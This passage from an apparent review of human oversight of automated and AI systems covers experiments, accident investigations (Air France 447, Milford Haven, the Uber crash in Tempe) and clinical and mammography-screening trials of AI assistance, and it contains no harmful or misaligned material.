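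An experiment on rail signalling has a similar limit, because it tested disruption to the railway, which is not the same as failure of the automation. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted conditions, and that performance varied least from person to person when automation was highest. They also thought that a middle level might bring much of the benefit with less cost and complexity.

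Designers can keep operators informed by showing them what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped when the automation controlled individual components of a plant, but not in a further experiment where it carried out whole procedures. Automation that carries out whole procedures is closer to a modern AI agent, so designers shouldn't assume that displaying an agent's activity will be enough.

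### Joint Activity Testing

An organisation buying an AI adviser needs to know how its staff will do when the adviser is wrong. Researchers at Ohio State University have developed a method for this called Joint Activity Testing. It works as follows:

1. The testers collect realistic cases on which the AI's performance ranges from very good to badly misleading.
2. People from the relevant profession judge the cases, some with the AI's help and some without.
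3. The testers score each person's judgement on each case.
4. They plot the scores against the difficulty of the case or the quality of the AI's output, with one line for each version of the tool and one for people without it.
5. They look for where a line drops steeply, and for where people with the AI fall below people without it.

A steep drop in performance is a sign of brittleness, meaning that the system does well up to some level of difficulty and then fails abruptly. Two tools can have the same average score even if one gets worse gradually and the other suddenly. A safety engineer would normally prefer the first, because people have more chance to notice that things are going wrong.

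Morey and Rayo say in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the method is designed to help predict how a system will respond to untested situations. Such predictions are reasonable for cases slightly harder than the tested ones, if the line on the graph is smooth, but much riskier for a new kind of failure. For example, a tool tested with predictions that are too high or too low might one day show the right prediction beside the wrong patient's name, and no point on the graph would represent that failure.

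### Nurses and an early warning tool

The largest of these tests had 462 participants, while most had 20 to 30. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who went on to have an emergency and low ratings to those who did not.

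Everyone could see the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions:

- no AI help
- a percentage showing how likely the AI thought an emergency was
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the percentage and the annotations

Participants did 53–67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the predictions made no significant difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) adds that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. A less conspicuous display might have had less influence, but the experiment did not test one.

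These percentages compare scores based on the ratings of concern, so a score that is 120% worse doesn't mean that participants misjudged every patient. Nobody's care depended on the ratings.

The AI struggled with some patients whom participants judged easily by themselves, so the two made different mistakes and had seemed like good partners. But participants given a misleading prediction for one of these patients consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, or the reverse. Further analysis suggested that they couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. Morey and colleagues believe that the AI changed how participants thought about the patients, and that participants weren't being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the machine. The ratings are consistent with that explanation, but they can't show what participants were thinking.

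An average would have hidden much of this. Take the middle of each range, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, and suppose that a hospital's AI is at its most misleading in one case in ten and at its most correct in the rest. The average change is then

0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108 = +43%.

The tool would look like a great success. On the same figures, the average stays positive until the AI is misleading in about 36% of cases. This illustration is rough, because the gains and losses come from different patients and most real predictions lie between the extremes. Still, it shows why Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) says that tests of such tools should, at a minimum, assess people and AI together and cover the full range of AI performance.

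The study's main weakness is that it used only ten patient cases. Its 462 participants give a precise picture of how people respond to those ten patients. But only a few of those cases can have had the most misleading predictions, and other patients might have produced a larger or smaller loss. The researchers had good reason to include many AI errors, but this means the results don't show how often nurses would meet a misleading prediction on a ward. Only 12 participants were licensed nurses, so the study is also poor evidence on whether experience protects people.

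Morey and colleagues warn against simply patching each failure found in testing, because every test misses some failures and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather help people recognise and recover from errors nobody anticipated. They admit their method is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and they are developing software and a simpler analysis to make it easier to use early in development.

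### Telling people where the AI fails

People may recover from an AI's errors more easily if they know where to expect them. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, tested this in two experiments in which participants controlled a changing process with an AI's support. The researchers told one group about a specific weakness of the AI, but not another.

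Participants who knew about the weakness did better, especially when the AI made a mistake. After using the system, the two groups trusted it about equally. The second experiment was more demanding and included a group without AI, which did worse than the participants who had it.

The warning worked better here than in the earlier experiment on miscalibrated confidence, where a warning led people to reject correct advice, probably because this one was more specific. Someone who hears that an AI is overconfident has reason to doubt everything it says, whereas someone who knows that it fails in one situation can check it there and rely on it elsewhere. Of the two kinds of loss described earlier, a specific warning can reduce the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases.

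Telling operators about a system's weakness only works if somebody knows the weakness. The tester of a narrow control system may be able to find its main fault and describe it in a sentence, but a general-purpose model has many weaknesses, and an update can remove some and add others. A list of fifty weaknesses would probably help operators less than a description of one, and it might falsely reassure them about everything not listed.

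### Matching the AI's pace to a person's

An AI can also be a poor partner because it acts too fast. *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) reports experiments using the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many onion soups as they can. The AI had learned the game by playing with copies of itself. In the first experiment, it could act on every frame. In the second, the researchers slowed the same AI so that the intervals between its actions matched those of human players.

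The analysis covered 62 pairs of people, 91 people who played with the fast AI and 85 who played with the slow one. The researchers divided the mixed pairs' average number of deliveries by the average for whichever did better, pairs of people or pairs of AIs. A ratio above 1 would mean the mixed pairs did best.

| | Fast AI | Slowed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs compared with the better same-type team | 0.13 | 0.75 |
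| Mixed pairs compared with two people | worse | worse |
| Two AIs compared with two people | better | about equal |
| Who did what in mixed pairs | the person did more of everything | the AI did more of the onions, the person more of the plating and delivery |

The jump from 0.13 to 0.75 is misleading because slowing the AI also slowed the teams of two AIs, which had set the standard in the first experiment. The mixed pairs therefore had a much lower score to match. Roessling and colleagues write that the change of pace did not improve the teams' overall performance. The clearer division of labour is better evidence that pace matters. With the slowed AI, the two cooks settled into different jobs, as one would hope to see in a team.

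Even then, mixed pairs did worse than two people. The AI had trained only with partners that moved at its own speed, which had not prepared it for a human partner at any pace, and the researchers suggest training it with partners of varying speeds. Slowing an AI also gives up one of its main advantages. This may be unavoidable in a shared kitchen, where the cooks get in each other's way. Where the person and the AI can work separately, it may be better to let the AI run fast and have it wait only when the person has to make a decision.

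### What simulators and students can establish

A simulator lets researchers produce a rare failure whenever they want, repeat it exactly, and measure how long people take to notice, without endangering anyone. Waiting for the same failure in a real plant could take decades. But people in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong, and they stay for hours instead of years. A crew that handles a failure well in a test might respond more slowly on an ordinary night after five years without one.

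Small tests also provide little evidence about rare mistakes. If 20% of crews would miss a particular failure, there is a 17% chance that all eight crews in an experiment would catch it. If 30 participants all recover from a failure, the true proportion who wouldn't could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it is below 1%, about 300 participants would all have to recover, and few organisations can find that many licensed operators for a test.

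Students are much easier to recruit than experts, and tests with them can show that a problem exists or that one design works better than another for people with their level of skill. These tests are a less reliable guide to how large the problem would be among experts, who have more knowledge of their own to check a machine's advice against. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large control-room experiments with novices, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. Developers of AI tools could likewise use large groups of students to find where a design fails, and a small number of experts to see whether it fails in the same places for them.

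## Accidents and operating experience in automated industries

Accident investigators can study how people responded to a failure that came after years of routine work, a situation that a simulator test can't reproduce. Aviation and the process industries collected such evidence long before modern AI, and much of it is relevant to an argument the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983.

### The argument of *Ironies of Automation*

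Bainbridge wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes. Her argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator whatever they can't work out how to automate. The leftovers are an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support.
2. One leftover task is watching for rare faults, which people do badly.
3. Another is taking over when the automation fails. This requires manual skill, knowledge of the process and a current picture of what it is doing, and an operator who only watches loses all three.
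4. A takeover usually means that something is wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary operation.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Operators also need a current picture of the process, which is easy to overlook. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

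Later evidence supports the first premise well, since de Winter and Dodou describe the same habit among designers. The second premise holds in a weaker form, because although Bainbridge called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible", the 1993 experiment with engine gauges suggests that people can do it well when they have no other task.

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even with little recent practice. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument.

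Even if all four premises hold, automation may still prevent accidents because there are fewer takeovers, though each may be more dangerous. Similarly, a more accurate AI can be safer even if its supervisor misses a larger share of its errors.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigator, the accident began with ice crystals that probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit.

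| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. He reads out warning messages and then asks his colleague several times to descend. |
| 2:10:36 | The speed on the left display becomes valid again. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
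| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

Nobody in the cockpit mentioned a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

Coordination between the crew and the automation broke down at the handover. The flight computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the normal protection against stalling was lost. The cockpit screen listed these consequences, but no message gave their cause. The system therefore only partly met Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

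Two other features probably misled them. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times, and at times it indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The BEA thinks the pilot probably followed it. The stall warning also stopped at very low measured speeds, because the software then rejected the readings that triggered it. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so a correct action seemed to set it off.

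The loss of airspeed readings alone need not have been dangerous. In a simulation of about the first 50 seconds, an aircraft with no pilot input gradually rolled left, but its pitch and height changed little. The pilot's inputs caused most of the climb that led to the stall.

Neither copilot had any high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, so the accident was not simply a case of faded skills. It better fits another of Bainbridge's warnings, that early automated systems relied on the skills of people who had once done the work manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

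### Manual flying and crew resource management

The BEA recommended that pilots regularly practise flying by hand close to a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. In 2013, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. It also issued a rule requiring simulator training in full stalls and in flying without reliable airspeed. Bainbridge had similarly proposed that plant operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical.

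Simulator practice leaves out the surprise of a real fault. Before the Air France accident, airline crews practised for unreliable airspeed in a scenario they knew was coming, and sometimes the only sign of the fault was that the airspeed readings disagreed. The Air France crew had to recognise the same fault without notice, amid many warnings in quick succession.

Airlines also train crews to work together, an approach called crew resource management (CRM). Crews learn to divide the work, say what they intend to do and challenge a captain who is making a mistake. The training grew out of a 1979 NASA workshop on accidents that crews had failed to prevent despite having enough technical skill. A few months earlier, a United Airlines crew had run out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing gear problem, although the flight engineer had pointed out that fuel was low.

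*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas et al., 2001) reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management (CRM) training. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and often behaved differently in simulators afterwards. The review could not establish whether the training prevented accidents, because accidents are too rare for most airlines to measure an effect.

The Air France copilots began much as CRM recommends, with one flying and the other working on the fault. Then they stopped telling each other what they were trying to do. The second copilot asked the first to descend but never gave him a target pitch angle or altitude. The BEA also found that instructors had no common standard for judging CRM skills, and that no rule required CRM training for two copilots working without the captain.

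### Milford Haven

A crew can also receive too many warnings. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and operators spent about five hours trying to restore normal operation. Meanwhile, liquid was flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut. The vessel filled and overflowed through its pressure relief system into the flare system, which was not built for so much liquid. At 13:23 a pipe failed, releasing about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

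In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The accident is best known for this alarm flood, but the operators had misunderstood the state of the plant much earlier. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, reports that the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. The displays also gave no adequate overview of the process. A display that compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out would have revealed the problem regardless of the valve indicator.

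The operators were partly at fault, but the HSE summary also lists poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had assessed for its consequences, and attempts by staff to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

### Fewer and better alarms

Bainbridge warned 11 years before the Milford Haven accident that large numbers of flashing red lights would confuse operators. After the accident, the industry adopted alarm rationalisation, in which engineers review every alarm and keep only those that require the operator to act. A summary of the accident by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends writing down the response to each alarm and limiting the number of alarms to what an operator can effectively monitor.

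A British industry guide, EEMUA 191, first published in 1999, set numerical targets:

| Alarms per operator | Acceptable | Excessive |
|---|---|---|
| Average in normal operation | no more than 1 in 10 minutes | more than 1 a minute |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | no more than 10 | more than 100 |

At Milford Haven, the rate was equivalent to 250 alarms in ten minutes. Even if the two operators had shared them equally, each would have had 125. The American standard ISA-18.2 defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. It suggests that floods should take up less than 1% of the time and that only about 5% of alarms should have the highest priority.

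These targets come more from industry experience than from controlled experiments. A plant can reduce alarms enough to meet them by raising the thresholds at which alarms sound, but operators may then learn of real faults too late. Grouping alarms that share a cause is safer. If one failed pump would set off 30 alarms, a single message naming the pump is more useful to the operator than all 30.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

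On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

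| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg. The software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each change discards her earlier movements, so the software fails to predict her path. |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an imminent collision, and a built-in delay of one second begins. |
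| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car starts to slow. |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel. |

Uber had added the delay because false detections could make the car brake hard for no reason. It had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving. The design therefore left the operator to handle emergencies that developed within seconds. Bainbridge had written that failures this fast need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the system if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, Fortune (2019) reported.

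The operator had been looking down towards her phone and did not brake until after the impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but called such long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It could have checked recordings of their behaviour but rarely did.

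### Hazard analysis with a control loop

Traditional hazard analysis focuses mostly on parts that could break. In Tempe, the radar detected Herzberg, the brakes worked and the software behaved as designed. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents like this one, in which parts that work as designed interact unsafely.

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, sends commands to a process, receives feedback and chooses its next command using a model of what the process is doing. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops and work out how each command could be unsafe and why a controller might issue it unsafely.

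For the test car, the loss is a death and the hazard is driving towards someone without enough room to stop. The software and the operator both control the car, and both can brake. The software gets feedback from the sensors. The operator gets it from the road, a display and the alert. STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Braking is unsafe if it is | Software | Operator |
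|---|---|---|
| missing when needed | It predicts that the person will not enter the car's path. | She is looking away from the road. |
| given when not needed | It reacts to a false detection, and the car behind hits the test car. | She misreads the display and brakes in fast traffic. |
| too late | It waits for one second after identifying the emergency. | She waits for an alert that comes too late. |
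| stopped too soon | It releases the brake when the classification changes. | She assumes that the software has taken over again. |

The "too late" row shows the dangerous interaction between software and operator. The software's delay left the operator to handle the emergency, but an operator who had come to trust the car might have been waiting for its alert.

The analysts then turn each unsafe command into a requirement. The car was going about 43 mph, or 19 metres a second. If an operator takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 55 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 2.9 seconds. An alert should therefore sound at least three seconds before a possible collision, even if the software can't yet classify the object. The radar detected Herzberg early enough for such an alert.

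Alerting the operator to every unclassified object near the road could produce another alarm flood. Having the car slow gently while the software is uncertain might be better. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

Such a table is easy to fill in after a crash. Published comparisons, many by STPA's developers and users, report that the method finds hazards that older methods miss. There is little evidence on whether organisations that use STPA have fewer accidents.

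### What accident reports can establish

All three accidents led to detailed public reports. Without such a report, it is hard to say whether people relied too much on a machine. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and most of the dead were children. The strike and the heavy loss of life are established. The US military is also known to have used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, in the campaign, but Maven's part in this strike has not been established. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. It also reported, according to the French summary *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, that Pentagon investigators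 blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on Maven. These accounts describe an internal review that the Pentagon had not released by 26 November, according to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, but that person could still have relied too much on Maven.

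Early accounts of an accident can also be wrong. The Tempe operator told NTSB investigators that she had been watching the driving system's display and had not used either of her phones before the crash. The final report concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

Hindsight affects even a thorough accident report. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew an event's outcome judged that outcome more likely, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. A reader of the Air France timeline knows that the aircraft is about to stall, but the crew did not. For 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, another warning was sounding because the aircraft had left its assigned altitude.

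The BEA tried to correct for hindsight by asking whether another crew would have responded the same way. It studied 13 other flights on which similar Airbus aircraft lost reliable airspeed while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time, and four crews did not correctly identify the problem. None of the records showed a crew applying the unreliable-airspeed procedure, but all 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits.

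Failing to use the procedure was therefore normal, and can't by itself explain why Air France 447 crashed. In 2003, both pilots of a TAM Airbus also raised the nose when the autopilot disconnected, and they set off the stall warning several times. The clearest difference between the two crews is how they responded to the warning. The TAM pilots pushed the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

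These comparisons don't give a crash rate. The BEA could study only flights with enough data, and left out several other events it knew about. To estimate how often such a handover fails, an investigator would also need to count the successful ones, but airlines may never report a problem the crew solved in half a minute.

Accident reports leave out almost all the malfunctions that pilots handle successfully. In NASA's *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook and colleagues (2019) made a rough estimate of how common these successes are. They assumed that pilots deal with a malfunction on 20% of flights and that human error causes 80% of accidents, which implies that pilots manage about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident caused by human error. Many of these malfunctions are minor, so the figure greatly overstates how often pilots prevent a crash.

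### The safety record of automated flying

Airline travel became far safer in the decades when it became highly automated. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) calculates that a passenger's risk of death worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold reduction.

Automation doesn't account for all of the improvement in flight safety. Over the same period, engines became more reliable, forecasts and air traffic control improved, crew training changed, and aircraft gained systems that warn of high ground and other traffic. The safety record is still strong evidence that automation hasn't made flying more dangerous overall, even if it has made some emergencies harder to handle.

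Other industries can't assume they will do as well as airlines by putting a person in charge of an AI. Airlines use automation that regulators have certified for specific functions, and two trained pilots normally supervise it. After a serious accident, investigators publish what went wrong, and manufacturers and airlines are expected to act on it. A company that has one employee supervise a general-purpose AI, and updates the AI every few months, has few of these safeguards.

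## Trials and records of AI assistance in everyday practice

An AI that improves people's answers to test cases may make little difference at work. Staff may be too busy to read its advice, and many patients recover whatever the diagnosis. Researchers therefore have to study the AI in ordinary use and follow the results far enough to see whether anyone is better off.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

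Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in medicine but is not a physician. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without an AI assistant. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, checked the officer's notes automatically and showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one. Officers were free to ignore the assistant.

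The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which officers had the AI. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77). The interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the AI may have prevented many failures or none.

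Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is "probably modest", which is slightly stronger than their data support. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, and 13 fewer would be a large improvement when only about 20 in 1,000 fail. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Under their assumptions about clustering and statistical power, detecting a smaller fall, from 2.0% to 1.5%, would take more than 30,000 patients.

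The AI clearly improved the notes. A panel of physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the AI. But officers could copy its suggestions into the record, so better notes don't necessarily mean better care. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or treated high blood pressure, although these comparisons were imprecise. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups. The model cost 4 US cents per patient, less than the estimated saving of 15 cents on antibiotics.

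### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw failure rate is slightly lower without the AI, but the adjusted odds ratio favours working with it. This can happen when the two groups contain different mixes of clinics. In the invented example below, the AI lowers the failure rate at both clinics, yet the AI group has the higher rate overall.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
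| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The AI group does worse overall only because three-quarters of its patients come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem.

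The Kenyan trial had the same kind of imbalance. The trial assigned officers at random, and some clinics ended up with far more patients in one group than in the other. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the other. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman than at clinics like Pipeline, the AI group started at a disadvantage. The adjustment also keeps a few busy officers with unusual failure rates from dominating the result.

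The estimated effect favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation but is weaker support than it appears, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The adjusted figure is still the better guide, but neither figure can be distinguished from no effect.

### What the officers did with the advice

An earlier version of the assistant gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, which officers did in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations, comparing the officer's first notes, the AI's advice and the final notes.

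- In 917 consultations (62%), the officer changed nothing in response to the AI.
- In 115 (7.8%), the AI recommended something potentially harmful. The final notes fully reflected the harmful advice in 25 of these cases and partly reflected it in 42.
- In 547 (37%), the officer's first notes already contained a safety concern. The AI's advice led the officer to remove the risk completely in 67 of these cases and partly in 51.

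Follow-up found no patients who had come to harm from the AI's advice.

Officers therefore followed 58% of the harmful advice, but the AI's help reduced only 22% of the risks in their first notes. The researchers conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice. A less alarming explanation is possible, because the two percentages could differ greatly even if officers ignored the AI. The researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that in most, the AI had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the notes. An officer who then changed nothing would count as having followed harmful advice, whereas following good advice required a change.

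The review gives better evidence of underreliance. In 362 consultations, the officer stuck to a potentially harmful plan even though the AI had given helpful advice. Some officers had lost confidence in the tool after it suggested tests or drugs that their clinics didn't have.

Officers in the later trial responded more often, at least to the most serious warnings. They fully or partly followed 77% of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed, and the panel judged 4% of those alerts unsafe or inappropriate. Automatic alerts may be harder to overlook than advice that officers must press a button to see. But red alerts cover only the most serious problems, so this comparison can't show that the new design caused the higher response rate.

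### Dividing the work in Swedish breast screening

In Kenya, the AI left the officer's job as it was and added advice. A Swedish trial called MASAI changed who does what. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European screening programmes, although the great majority show no cancer. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the new arrangement:

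1. An AI system, Transpara, gives each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads those scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those scored 10, about 7% of the total.
3. The radiologists know the score from the start, but turn on the AI's marks around suspicious areas only after reading the images themselves.
4. The radiologists decide whether to call the woman back for more tests.

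In 2021 and 2022, the trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. The last three rows of the table come from the final results, reported in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
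| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that were found before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. They were the trial's main outcome because they show whether radiologists missed more dangerous cancers when they did 44% less reading. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the comparison group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The result rules out a larger increase but doesn't establish that the AI reduced interval cancers.

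The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with the AI and 93 without it, so the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been detected during the follow-up period without the AI. Finding them early may have spared some women worse disease later, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Reassuringly, both groups had the same number of low-grade in situ cancers, the kind least likely to become dangerous. But *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

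How the AI fitted into the work probably affected the results. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which AI support increased cancer detection by only 4–5%, compared with 29% in MASAI. They suggest the software or the working arrangement could explain the difference. In MASAI, radiologists could tell from the risk score how common cancer was among the images they were reading. The designers hoped this would make them more alert on high-risk images and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones. They were deliberately using the shifts in decision threshold that psychologists find when targets are rare.

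The radiologists also used their own judgment instead of simply following the AI. Their instructions were to recall every woman in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of that group. Recalling them all would have added about 400 recalls to the actual 1,110.

MASAI tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't show how much of the result came from the scores, the marks or the second reader. The trial is strong evidence of augmentation in real screening, but it isn't evidence of complementarity because it had no group in which the AI worked alone.

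### Radiologists who chose when to use the AI

A larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of what the radiologists add. It followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use an AI viewer. The viewer tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

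After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7 to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women in both groups. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI.

The adjustment matters a lot because the radiologists' choice of viewer was far from random. Some used the AI viewer for examinations it had tagged as normal and their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. This put more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers learned of this habit during the study and had to change their planned analysis.

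The difference in recall rates also reversed after adjustment, as the difference in failure rates had in Kenya. The raw rate was higher with the AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), but the adjusted rate was slightly lower (37.4 against 38.3). The radiologists' habit of using the AI mainly for normal examinations can't explain this, because it would have lowered the raw recall rate with the AI. A more likely reason is that radiologists who recalled more women in general also used the AI more. The analysis adjusted for both the AI's tag and the pair of radiologists, but a study like this can't rule out the effects of unrecorded differences.

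The study's logs record what happened when the AI and a radiologist disagreed:

| | AI tagged the examination normal | AI raised a safety-net alert |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 2,233 |
| Radiologist's response | sent 8,032 to a group of colleagues for review | accepted 1,077 alerts |
| Women recalled as a result | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |

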